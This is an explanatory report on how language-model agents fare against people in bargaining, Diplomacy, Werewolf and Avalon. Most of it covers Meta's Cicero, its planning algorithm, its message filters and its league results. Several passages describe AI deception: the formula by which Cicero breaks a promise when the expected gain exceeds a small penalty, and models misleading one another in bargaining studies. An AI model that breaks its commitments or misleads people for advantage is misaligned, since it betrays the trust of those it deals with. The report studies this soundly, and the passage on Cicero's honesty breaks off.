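# How language models perform against people in negotiation, Diplomacy and social deduction games

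## What do these games ask of a player, and what counts as adapting to an opponent?

Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce new text. Researchers have had them play the board game Diplomacy, bargain over prices, and play hidden-role party games such as Werewolf and Avalon. In these games, people talk, make promises, bluff and compete. An agent, in this field, is a program that chooses one player's messages and moves. It is built around a language model and sometimes has other components. The best-known agent is Cicero, which Meta entered in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. Games suit this research because an experimenter can compare what a player said with what the player then did, while real disputes rarely leave such a clear record.

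### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, territories that each allow their owner to keep one army or fleet on the board. Russia starts with four and everyone else with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A player who holds 18 at the end of a fall turn wins outright. Otherwise, the game ends when the surviving players agree to a draw or when it reaches a limit that the players set beforehand.

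Each game year in Diplomacy has a spring turn and a fall turn, and each turn opens with talks. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) sets 30 minutes of talks for the first turn and 15 minutes for later ones. Players may say anything to anyone, in private if they like. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start.

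The talks matter because of how combat works. Every unit has a strength of one, and equal forces block each other, so an army needs support to push even a lone army out of a province. If a French army in Paris supports a French army moving from Marseilles to Burgundy, the attack has a strength of two, and a single defender in Burgundy must retreat. A unit may also support another player's unit, and much of the bargaining is over this kind of help.

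Promises in Diplomacy are not binding. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia and then orders the army to stay, so the German units that were to move up behind it cannot move. But the publisher's shorter *Quick Start Rules* warn that consistent liars end up without allies. No power begins with enough units to eliminate another alone, so a player needs allies to grow and has to outgrow them to win.

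*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes broken commitments from lies. A broken commitment is a move that a player promised in a message and then did not make, so it can be detected by checking the player's final orders. A lie is a message that its sender knows to be false. A player who agrees to move to Sweden, then spots a threat to Denmark and goes there without telling anyone, has broken a commitment but did not lie when making it. A player who knowingly spreads a false rumour about a third player has lied, but checking the orders won't reveal it.

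### Bargaining over a price

The simplest negotiation has one buyer, one seller and one number to settle. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses the sale of a bag of rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2, and the seller can sell it there for $1. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The range between them is the bargaining zone, and any price inside it leaves both better off than walking away.

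If the buyer's limit is *b*, the seller's limit is *s* and the price is *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. The two gains always add up to *b* − *s*, here one dollar, so the price only determines how they divide the dollar. A price of $1.50 splits it evenly. They gain the dollar only if they reach a deal, so they share an interest in agreeing but have opposed interests over the price.

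Usually neither side knows the other's limit, and each would like the other to guess wrong. A seller who convinces the buyer that the rice cost $1.80 may sell it for $1.90, but one who exaggerates too much loses the sale. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a classic result by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite, who showed that when both limits are private, no trading procedure that people would enter freely, and in which honesty is the best strategy, can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. Some deals therefore fail because the limits are private, not because anyone played badly. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, there is no zone of possible agreement, and an agent is right to refuse a deal.

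Researchers can use the zone to measure style as well as outcomes. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) sets a seller's limit of $225,000 and a buyer's of $235,000, scores an opening offer by its distance from the $230,000 midpoint, and counts the turns in which a negotiator refuses to concede. Real negotiations often cover more than one issue. *Reservation point*, a reference entry from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, adds vacation time and work assignments to a salary example. With several issues, the parties can trade something one of them values little for something the other values a lot.

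### Werewolf and Avalon

In a social deduction game, a hidden minority lies about its role and the majority tries to identify it. Werewolf, also known as Mafia, alternates between night and day. At night the werewolves, who know each other, secretly kill a villager. By day the survivors argue and vote to eliminate a suspect, who may well be innocent. One villager, the seer, can learn a player's allegiance each night, but sharing that information makes the seer an obvious target. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win once they equal the villagers in number.

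Avalon leaves everybody in the game until the end and gives the players harder evidence. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, use a version with four Good and two Evil players and five quests, for parties of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4 members. Players propose a party, discuss it and vote on it. If the vote passes, the party's members secretly choose whether the quest succeeds, and one vote to fail is enough to sink it. Good needs three successes and Evil three failures. (The commercial game adds special roles. Merlin, for instance, is a Good player who knows who is Evil and has to guide the others without giving himself away.)

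Players reason partly by logic and partly by guesswork. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example with five players, two of them Evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest and it fails, then Carol and Dave go on the next and it fails too. Each pair must contain one Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. The votes don't show which member of each pair is Evil, so the players have to go by what people say. An Evil player can also let a quest succeed to earn trust, so a success proves little about who is Good.

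### Where an unbeatable strategy exists, and where it does not

Computers reached superhuman play at chess, Go and two-player poker before they could play Diplomacy well, partly for mathematical reasons. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, and that each player has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that secures at least that value on average against any opponent. If the game treats both sides alike, the value is zero, and a player with such a strategy cannot lose in the long run. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that introduced Cicero, that certain learning algorithms will find this strategy by playing against themselves, given enough computing power.

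In rock-paper-scissors, for example, when a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time wins, loses and ties equally often, whatever the opponent plays. No opponent can average more than zero against this strategy, even one who knows it in advance.

Suppose a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this does best by always playing paper, which beats rock half the time, loses to scissors a quarter of the time, and gains an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point per round. (Rock would average zero and scissors would lose a quarter of a point.) This gain is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knows the strategy can gain by playing the best reply to it. The even mix has an exploitability of zero.

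The even mix is safe but wins nothing on average from the rock-lover, so being unbeatable is different from taking full advantage of a weak opponent. Taking full advantage means giving up that safety, because a player who switches to constant paper loses a full point per round to anyone who answers with scissors.

This protection disappears once players can form alliances. Suppose three people may divide $3 in any way that two of them agree on. Whatever the third proposes, the other two can split the money and leave her with nothing, so no strategy guarantees her any money. Diplomacy has the same structure on a larger scale. It is a mixed-motive game, in which players gain by cooperating with some opponents while competing with all of them. Such games still have equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. But playing an equilibrium strategy does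 not protect a player when two others change theirs together or were never playing the equilibrium.

A second obstacle is convention, since an ally has to understand an offer and believe it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that an agent trained only against itself may settle on habits that work with copies of itself but baffle people, and that more computing power does not fix this. They note an exception in multiplayer poker, where self-play produced superhuman results, perhaps because the game offers few chances to cooperate. So the number of players seems to matter less than whether they can help each other.

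Bargaining has only two players, but von Neumann's theorem does not apply to it because both can lose. In the rice example, a seller who insists on $1.90 makes 90 cents from a buyer who gives in and nothing from a buyer who refuses to go above $1.50, while a seller who asks $1.50 makes 50 cents from either. Insisting earns more on average only if more than five buyers in nine give in. The best strategy therefore depends on who the buyers are, and the seller can guarantee only the market price.

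Werewolf and Avalon resemble two-player zero-sum games because one team wins and the other loses. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a two-team game is equivalent to a two-player one if teammates can share information without limit. Villagers cannot do this because they do not know who their teammates are, so a villager who reasons perfectly can still lose if confused teammates vote wrongly.

### What people do about an opponent, and what adaptation is

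In a zero-sum game, a player can ignore the opponent's habits and still be safe. In the games above, a good player has to respond to the other players, who also respond to them. Three of the ways people respond to a machine player are of particular interest.

People may notice that an opponent is a machine, for example from an odd message or an offer that makes no sense on the board. They can believe this and still play as before. In a game of alliances, though, the belief may matter, because a player who has identified the machine can refuse to help it or recruit others against it.

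People may also retaliate, often hurting themselves as well. A buyer who feels cheated may turn down the rice at $1.90 and pay $2 on the market. A betrayed Diplomacy player may spend the remaining turns attacking the traitor and let a third player win. An agent that considers only the immediate payoff of a move will underestimate this risk.

Finally, people may change strategy because they have learned how the opponent plays and expect to gain from it, like the rock-paper-scissors player who switches to paper. A buyer might discover that the seller's price drops every time she mentions a cheaper offer elsewhere, and start inventing such offers. She could do this without being angry or knowing that the seller is a machine.

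An agent adapts when an opponent's behaviour causes it to change its play. A Diplomacy agent that makes peace in 1903 and attacks in 1905 may be responding to a betrayal, or it may simply have more armies. A clean test is to hold the position fixed, vary only the opponent's behaviour, and see whether the agent's play differs.

A player can adapt to an opponent within one game or from one game to the next. Within a game, a language model receives the conversation so far as part of its input, so an earlier threat or lie can affect its next message. Unlike a person, it keeps nothing between games unless its developers store a record of past play or train it further. It could therefore answer every message sensibly and still fall for the same trick in game after game.

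Learning an opponent's weakness also takes people time. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses evenly at random will play rock at least five times in ten rounds about 20% of the time, so five rocks in ten rounds is weak evidence of a preference for rock. An experiment in which each person meets the agent only once or twice gives people little chance to find its weaknesses, so their failure to find any is weak evidence that it is hard to exploit. Any gains they do make are a lower bound on what a fully informed opponent could gain.

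### Four kinds of study

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in a Diplomacy league whose website disclosed in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that a machine was in their particular game until the research was over. This design measures how an agent fares against people playing as they normally do. It is less suited to measuring whether they notice the agent, because nobody asks the players for their suspicions and a player who has one may keep quiet. Players in that league also could not see each other's usernames during games, so they had little opportunity to act on a grudge from an earlier game or exploit a weakness they had found in one.

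In Wongkamjan and colleagues' study, players knew they might face an AI. The researchers asked them to mark messages as lies and name the opponents they took for an AI. They also recorded each player's intended moves before the talks, to see whose plans the conversations changed. This design is suited to studying detection, trust and persuasion directly, but asking people to identify AIs prompts them to look for one, and that suspicion may change how they behave. Comparing these games with games from another study where players weren't told about the AI cannot isolate the effect of knowing, because the players and conditions also differ. Isolating it would require randomly choosing which players to tell.

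*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models playing the same game separately. First, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, and each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Groups made up only of models then played with the same starting chips and values, so differences in offers or profits can be attributed to the players. But no person received a model's offer, so the study can't show how people would react to one. An offer that another copy of the model accepts might seem insulting or overly generous to a human.

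In a model-against-model study, every player is a language model. Such games are cheap to run and easy to control. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 320 negotiations for each model they tested, varying who knew whose reservation price. Because they had set the prices themselves, they could check every claim the models made about them. This design measures how models treat each other, including how often they mislead, but there is no human to notice, retaliate or change strategy, so any conclusion about people needs separate evidence. Rahimirad and colleagues ran 20 Avalon games for each pairing of agent teams, then sought that evidence for their agent in a second study with human participants.

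## How does Cicero decide what to say and which moves to make?

Cicero combines a planner with a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other six players will order, then picks Cicero's orders in response. The language model writes messages that fit this plan, and filters throw out bad drafts. The planner runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero submits its latest plan when the talks end.

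Meta's researchers divided the work this way because a language model trained on human messages writes fluent Diplomacy talk but often proposes illegal or foolish moves. With a planner choosing the moves, the language model only has to put them into words.

### Teaching a language model to write about a plan

The team began with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already trained on internet text. They trained it further on games from webDiplomacy.net, where people play Diplomacy online. The site supplied 125,261 games, and 40,408 of them contained messages, almost 13 million in all. The model learned to predict each message from the sender's earlier conversations, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale from one to five. During play the team set the rating to five, so that the model imitated roughly the best fifth of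 players.

Imitating people produces messages a person might plausibly write, whether or not they help Cicero. To steer the messages, the team based each on an intent, the planned moves for Cicero and its conversation partner. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays England. If the intent is to move an English army to Belgium, Cicero asks France for support there. If the intent is to move the army to Norway and help France into Belgium, Cicero offers France support instead.

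To learn this link between plans and words, the model needed human messages labelled with the plans behind them, but the records contained only messages and final orders. Final orders are poor labels because a sender may have lied or changed plans later in the turn. So the team trained another model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as the labels.

To deal with lies, Cicero's developers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, based on an estimate of how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To deal with changes of plan, they cut each conversation off at the message they wanted to label and added an invented line from each side confirming that it had entered the orders. The model then predicted moves as though the talks had just ended in agreement. A request to move from Munich to Burgundy therefore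 got the label "Munich to Burgundy", even if the other player later refused.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The predicted orders contained the right moves 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version of the labelling model.

Two expert players then rated messages written for 126 game situations. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with the agent's plan when the model received intents, and 83% when it received the board but no intents. They rated 37% of the messages as high quality with intents and 29% without. The experts were on the research team and had picked the situations themselves, but they did not know which model wrote each message.

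### Predicting what the other players will do

The planner starts from an anchor policy, a list of possible moves with the predicted probability that a human would make each one. This policy is learned from the webDiplomacy games and depends on the conversation, so a promise or a threat changes what Cicero expects.

Used on its own, such a prediction is easy to distort with a false message. In one position from Brown and colleagues, it gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then wrote to England, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had agreed to nothing, yet the predicted chance of a convoy to Belgium jumped to 85%. In human games, people mostly send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned that the message and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

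Cicero corrects for this with piKL, a planning algorithm from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that each player seeks a good result but also tends to play as people usually do in that situation. For any one player, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value of

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

- π is the policy under consideration for this player.
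- u(π) is the player's expected score from π, given the policies that the algorithm currently predicts for everyone else. A player's score is the square of its supply centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%.
- τ is the anchor policy.
- D(π ‖ τ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. For each move a, multiply π(a) by the natural logarithm of π(a)/τ(a), and then add up the results. The total is zero when the policies match, and it grows as π puts more weight on moves that people rarely make.
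- λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from the anchor. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habit, and a small λ lets expected score dominate.

A player's best policy depends on what the others do, and theirs depend on it, so the algorithm works in rounds. In round t it computes a fresh policy pₜ for each player and blends it into the running average πₜ:

pₜ(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Qₜ₋₁(a) / λ)

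πₜ = ((t − 1)/t) · πₜ₋₁ + (1/t) · pₜ

Here Qₜ₋₁(a) is the player's expected score from move a if the others follow their average policies from the previous round. The function exp is the exponential, and ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results into probabilities that add up to one. In the tenth round, for example, the old average has nine tenths of the weight and the new policy has one tenth. Jacob and colleagues proved that the process settles into an equilibrium in which no player can raise its U by changing only its own policy.

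Suppose, as an invented example, that Cicero is predicting whether a neighbour will support it or attack it. After a friendly conversation, the anchor gives support a probability of 80% and attack 20%, so the odds of an attack start at 0.25 to 1. The neighbour's expected score is 0.25 if it supports and 0.30 if it attacks, λ is 0.05, and for simplicity these values stay fixed from round to round. Because the 0.05 advantage of attacking equals λ, the algorithm multiplies the odds of an attack by e, about 2.72. This raises them to 0.68 to 1, a probability of about 40%.

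This 40% is the best compromise under the formula. It gives the neighbour an expected score of 0.270 and a penalty of about 0.005, so U is about 0.265. Sticking to the anchor gives a U of 0.260, and always attacking gives 0.300 minus a penalty of 0.080, or 0.220.

Now suppose the neighbour sends a hostile message, and the anchor moves to 10% support and 90% attack. The board has not changed, so neither have the expected scores. The odds of an attack are now 9 to 1 before the adjustment and 24.5 to 1 after it, which is about 96%. The same calculation with other values of λ gives these predictions:

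| λ | Chance of attack after the friendly talk | Chance of attack after the hostile message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 91% |

A neighbour with a low λ is an opportunist who attacks whatever the conversation was like, while one with a high λ mostly acts as the conversation suggests. Because the neighbour's λ is unknown, Cicero uses a version of the algorithm that draws λ at random in each round from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it scales up when the position is volatile. Its plans therefore have to work against both kinds of player.

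Jacob and colleagues tested the method in no-press Diplomacy, the variant without messages. It predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. That seems plausible, since people plan, and a program that only copies them reproduces common moves without the calculation that keeps a good player from blundering.

### Choosing Cicero's own orders

Diplomacy talks are private, so France cannot react to a deal Cicero makes with Austria. Cicero therefore runs the algorithm separately with each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. It considers up to 35 sets of orders per player and runs 256 rounds for each pair. In each round, a faster model that ignores dialogue fills in the moves of the remaining five players.

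These separate predictions miss a further point, because other players make secret deals too. If Germany supports a French move, the two sets of orders have to match. So Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and gives more weight to combinations that fit together in the way coordinated human orders do. It then picks, from its own candidate moves, the one with the highest value of

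u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score from move a, τ(a) is the anchor's probability for that move, and λ is 0.003. Because λ is small, Cicero can depart from what a person would probably do after the same conversation if doing so raises its expected score enough.

This formula also determines whether Cicero keeps a promise. Suppose, in another invented case, that Cicero has promised not to attack, and the anchor gives 98% to keeping the promise and 2% to breaking it. The two penalties differ by 0.003 × log(0.98/0.02), or about 0.012, so Cicero will break the promise if attacking raises its expected score by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

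### Why the planner needed human games

The planner needs a reliable estimate of how good each position is. Records of human games are not enough to produce one, because roughly 100,000 games give only that many final results, and a final result is a noisy measure of a position's value several game years earlier. Self-play can generate far more games, but it brings the problem of conventions described in the previous section.

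Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured this problem in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. They trained an agent called DORA entirely on games against itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, they put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games. DORA scored 11%, below the equal share of 14.3%.

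One SearchBot scored just 1.1% against six DORAs, so DORA had not simply become a weak player. Even DORAs from separate training runs could not work together, and a single copy from one run scored between 3% and 8% against six copies from the other. A support order fails unless it names exactly the move that the ally makes, so even small differences in habit disrupt cooperation.

The researchers kept self-play but used piKL inside it, so that the agent improved while staying close to human habits. This first produced Diplodocus, a no-press agent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested it over 200 games with 62 people, who knew that each game contained one machine but not which player it was. Each of four agents played 50 games. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, an agent trained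 only to exploit imitated human play averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%. On a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting country, the Diplodocus versions came first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. The margins of error were wide (the second-ranked player, a person, averaged 25% over 13 games), and the researchers do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best humans. DORA's much lower score shows that the trouble with conventions also arises with real people.

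The researchers also asked three experts to judge the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. One liked the version called Diplodocus-High but thought its main weakness was that it couldn't adapt, since it often kept proposing the same alliance after another player declined. Another preferred Diplodocus-Low but thought people could exploit it because they could predict what would make it change alliances. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

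Brown and colleagues report that in Meta's earlier no-press experiments, several players tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, but often could not tell it from the other players. This was one of the team's reasons for not telling people when they were playing Cicero.

Cicero's position estimates come from a similar kind of self-play, in which the simulated players are kept close to a model of how all seven human players move together. Human allies coordinate their orders through private talks, so the model reflects the effects of those talks even though it is given no messages. The team did not simulate the conversations themselves because that would have taken too much computation.

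### From a plan to a message

Once Cicero has a plan, it chooses what to propose to the player it is writing to. It bases its own half of the intent on the move it currently plans to make. For the partner's half, it considers moves that the planner rates as fairly likely and that people would naturally discuss at that point, then picks the one that helps Cicero most. Its proposals are therefore self-interested, but usually realistic enough for the partner to accept.

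Cicero bases its messages on the moves it actually plans to make, which keeps it largely honest but can reveal too much. If it plans to attack the person it is writing to, the message may give away the attack. People rarely announce an attack to the victim, so the language model also has few examples of such messages to learn from.

The filters deal with this and with the ordinary mistakes of language models. Sixteen classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen for nonsense. The team trained them on real messages and damaged copies, such as a message with one place name swapped for another. The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set and rejected 53% of Cicero's drafts in the league games.

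Another filter drops a message if it would make Cicero's planned move look less likely to a reader. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan but also rejected about a quarter of those that didn't.

To avoid leaking its plans, Cicero can also draft eight messages, rerun piKL as though it had sent each one, and estimate its expected score. If the estimates differ enough, which happens about 15% of the time, it discards the worst three messages and picks at random from the rest. Experts preferred the messages it kept to the ones it discarded 62% of the time.

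Simple rules block repeated messages, offensive language and talk about things Cicero cannot know, such as a previous game. Some mistakes still get through. In a test game, Cicero proposed that Italy move an army to Venice, then objected to that move, and Italy pointed out the contradiction.

A separate model decides whether Cicero should message a player. The team added rules that make Cicero send more messages than it would with this model alone, because the top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player.

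Brown and colleagues also ran simulations in which every player was a program. One Cicero among six agents that only imitated human moves and messages averaged a score of 32%, while one imitator among six Ciceros averaged 4.5%. This is good evidence that planning helps against players who do not plan. Cicero scored slightly higher, about 36%, without its intents and filters, but the simulations could not show whether these help, because the imitators responded to the number of messages they received, whatever the messages contained. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50%.

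### Changing the plan within a turn

Cicero recomputes its intents as messages come in and go out, so one reply can change both its next message and its orders. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England, though both would gain by stopping. Cicero proposes a truce that would leave England free to deal with Russia and Cicero free to deal with Italy. The researchers then compare its plans after three possible replies:

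- **England agrees** to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw. It pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.
- **England is hostile**, and says it cannot trust Cicero not to betray it. Cicero predicts an English attack with about 90% probability, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh.
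- **England tries to take advantage** by agreeing to leave the Channel only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls its fleet back but keeps its armies at the coast, because leaving both places would make it too vulnerable.

The position is the same in all three cases and only the reply differs, so the example meets the test for adaptation set out in the previous section. In the last case, England's proposal made the requested moves more likely under the anchor policy, but the planner still gave them a low expected score, so Cicero didn't need to recognise a trick. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often Cicero responds this sensibly.

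For the league games, Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's actual orders with those it would have given before each turn's talks. The talks raised the number of support moves per game that matched what the supported player did from 2.1 to 2.6. The human players averaged 3.5, so Cicero changed its plans in response to talks but still coordinated less well than people.

The league's games allowed only five minutes of talks per turn, so the team had to take shortcuts. They used a separate machine for each conversation, and only a new message from the other player in that conversation could interrupt a draft in progress. A message to Germany could therefore go out before Cicero had taken account of what France had just written. Cicero also reused an intent when it sent several messages without receiving any in between.

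### What the design leaves out

During play, Cicero uses piKL to discount claims that the sender will make a move against their own interest. It does not estimate whether a message is a lie, so it can miss lies in which the claimed move would be good for the sender. The team used a rough lie detector only to clean the training data.

In the worked example, the hostile message raised the predicted chance of an attack from 40% to 96% although nothing on the board had changed, and it would have done so even if the neighbour was bluffing. If the neighbour would earn only 0.15 from attacking and 0.25 from supporting, the predicted chance after the same message would be about 55%. A bluff therefore works as well as the truth if the threatened move is plausible, but has much less effect on the prediction if it is not.

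Cicero also doesn't model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. Its position estimates depend on the board and recent orders but not on the messages, so an attack that breaks a promise gets the same estimate as one that doesn't, though the victim may be much angrier. Only the small penalty in the formula for choosing orders discourages Cicero from breaking a promise. It can therefore make a promise honestly and break it later.

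The planner reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. Intents also include moves for later turns, but a model that imitates people produces those without planning. Cicero can discuss a campaign against Turkey two years ahead, but it does not compare such campaigns or work out which one to propose. An intent also cannot represent a question asked to gain information, a secret shared to win trust, or an explanation of an earlier move. The language model may write such messages because people do, but the planner does not choose them.

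Cicero's models take input only from the current game. An old betrayal stays in the message history and can affect their predictions until that game ends, but it has no effect on later games.

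## How well did Cicero do against people who did not know it was a machine?

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta's team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league, where it played against 82 different people. Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. This is good evidence that Cicero could outscore a mixed group of people in a fast version of the game. It is much weaker evidence about how Cicero would do against people who had worked out that it was a machine, because almost nobody in the league seems to have done so.

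### The league and its scoring

The league ran on webDiplomacy.net, the site Cicero's training games came from. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and play stopped at the end of game year 1908 if nobody had won by then, which kept games under two hours. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play, or about 130 per game.

If a player reached 18 supply centres, the league gave that player 100% and everyone else zero. If nobody did, it used the same scoring that Cicero plans with, in which each player's score is the square of their supply-centre count divided by the sum of all seven squares. For example, if the seven powers finish on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the leader scores 42%, the runner-up 27% and the third player 15%. Cicero's average was close to what the runner-up would get in that game.

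The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. Cicero's average therefore determines its opponents' average. Its 25.8% left 74.2% for the other six players, or 12.4% each. Cicero scored more than twice as much as its opponents partly because its own success lowered their average. It scored about 1.8 times the average for all seven players.

Cicero's lead probably wasn't luck. Its average score over 40 games was 11.5 percentage points above that of an average seat. The typical error in that average would be about 7 points if every game had ended in either 0% or 100% for Cicero, and it is smaller than that because the real scores were less spread out.

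Cicero's exact rank is less certain. The supplement to Bakhtin and colleagues' paper lists the average score of every player in Cicero's games. Nine people did better than Cicero, but six of them played only one game, and one good game is enough for a high average. Among the 46 players with more than one game, Cicero came fourth, in the top 10%. Among the 19 with at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. The person in third place averaged 24.5% over six games, so a single different result could have swapped second and third.

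Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament had 21 participants, who could play up to six games each, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. Only six of the 21 played at least five games, so most of Cicero's rivals had fewer chances to get three good results.

Cicero's opponents seem to have varied widely in skill. Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, the Cicero team said that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league. It included newcomers as well as people who had done well in other tournaments. A commenter called Specialist-Regret241, who claimed to have finished ahead of Cicero in two games out of three, also described a wide range of skill. The commenter thought that the league had no top players, though some of the people who had helped to test the format were pretty good.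 An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the scores are consistent with it, since 14 of the 82 people scored zero in every game they played with Cicero. "Human-level" therefore means the level of this league, and Cicero's results there don't show how it would do against the best players.

### What the players knew and noticed

The league's players had only the website's general notice about AI research, which mentioned that some game modes included AI agents. Bakhtin and colleagues say they did not tell them more because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human. They also expected players who knew about it to look for it and then favour or avoid it, which would make its score a poor measure of its skill. When the researchers later told the players, they also asked for permission to publish the conversations and offered to talk to them directly.

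No message during a game suggested that anyone thought they were playing with a machine. After one game, a player wrote in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Cicero made odd mistakes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these did not reveal it as a machine because players were in a hurry and people sometimes make similar mistakes.

That explanation seems reasonable, but nobody asked the players about their suspicions, so their silence is weak evidence that they had none. On the day Meta announced Cicero, the blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022) proposed a more direct test, in which players would be rewarded for spotting the AI. It also raised the question of what would happen if players were warned. Good players might find weaknesses to exploit, gang up on the machine, or seek it out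 as an ally if it turned out to be good at spotting opportunities.

### What chance the opponents had to adapt

Cicero's 40 games had 240 opposing seats, an average of about three for each of the 82 people. Going by the scores in the supplement, 37 people met Cicero only once, while 18 people met it between 5 and 11 times and filled 129 of the seats. So more than half the seats went to people who had several chances to learn how it played.

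Those 18 regulars averaged about 14.4% in games with Cicero, and the other 64 people averaged about 10.0%. The regulars may have got better at handling Cicero with practice, but it seems more likely that the keenest players were simply better at Diplomacy. The supplement gives each person's average but not their results in order, so it can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

Even regular players had trouble learning about Cicero in particular, because games hid usernames and the remark about "one of Cicero's accounts" implies that it used several. A player who noticed that an opponent always proposed the same kind of truce could not tell whether they were facing the same opponent in a later game.

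The short turns also helped Cicero. A player who divides five minutes of talks evenly among six opponents has 50 seconds for each. Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, said in the Reddit session that the team first planned to use games with 24-hour turns, but a single game can take months, so they could not have collected enough of them. She expected the slower games to be harder for Cicero, because people write longer messages in them and have time to question the agent about its mistakes, which could lead it to make more. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy player on the team, added that an agent that answers within five minutes at any hour would also seem strange.

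Opponents could still retaliate within a game, but the fixed end date made this less of a threat. A player who breaks a promise near the end of 1908 leaves the victim no turns to retaliate. The league's published results are mostly scores and counts of messages and orders, so they don't show how people responded when Cicero attacked them or how well it coped.

Dinan said that many people try to make a traitor lose even when this hurts their own position, whereas Cicero was built to do what is best for itself. Noam Brown, another developer, said that if all of Cicero's moves are equally good, for instance because it is certain to lose, it plays as a person would, which may include revenge. Cicero's models could read only a limited stretch of conversation, typically the last few turns, so a betrayal in 1902 would normally drop out of the text they read long before the game ended. This had advantages,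 since Cicero could work with a former enemy when that helped its position, but a player who had broken several promises might look to Cicero like someone who had broken one.

The league also cannot show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation, because the team did not enter a version that played the same way without negotiating. Dinan said they decided against it because people would have found such an agent frustrating and soon recognised it as a machine. Tactics may explain much of Cicero's success, since it outscored people even though its support orders matched other players' moves less often than people's did.

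Despite these limits, Yoram Bachrach, a DeepMind computer scientist who had worked on Diplomacy but not on Cicero, called the results "spectacular" in *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, a USC ICT news report from the time. Brown said that when his team began, it expected such an agent to take about ten years.

### Was Cicero honest?

Meta AI presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player, and a promotional video quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* called it "fundamentally honest". Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level performance by making Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because all its messages matched the actions it was planning when it sent them.

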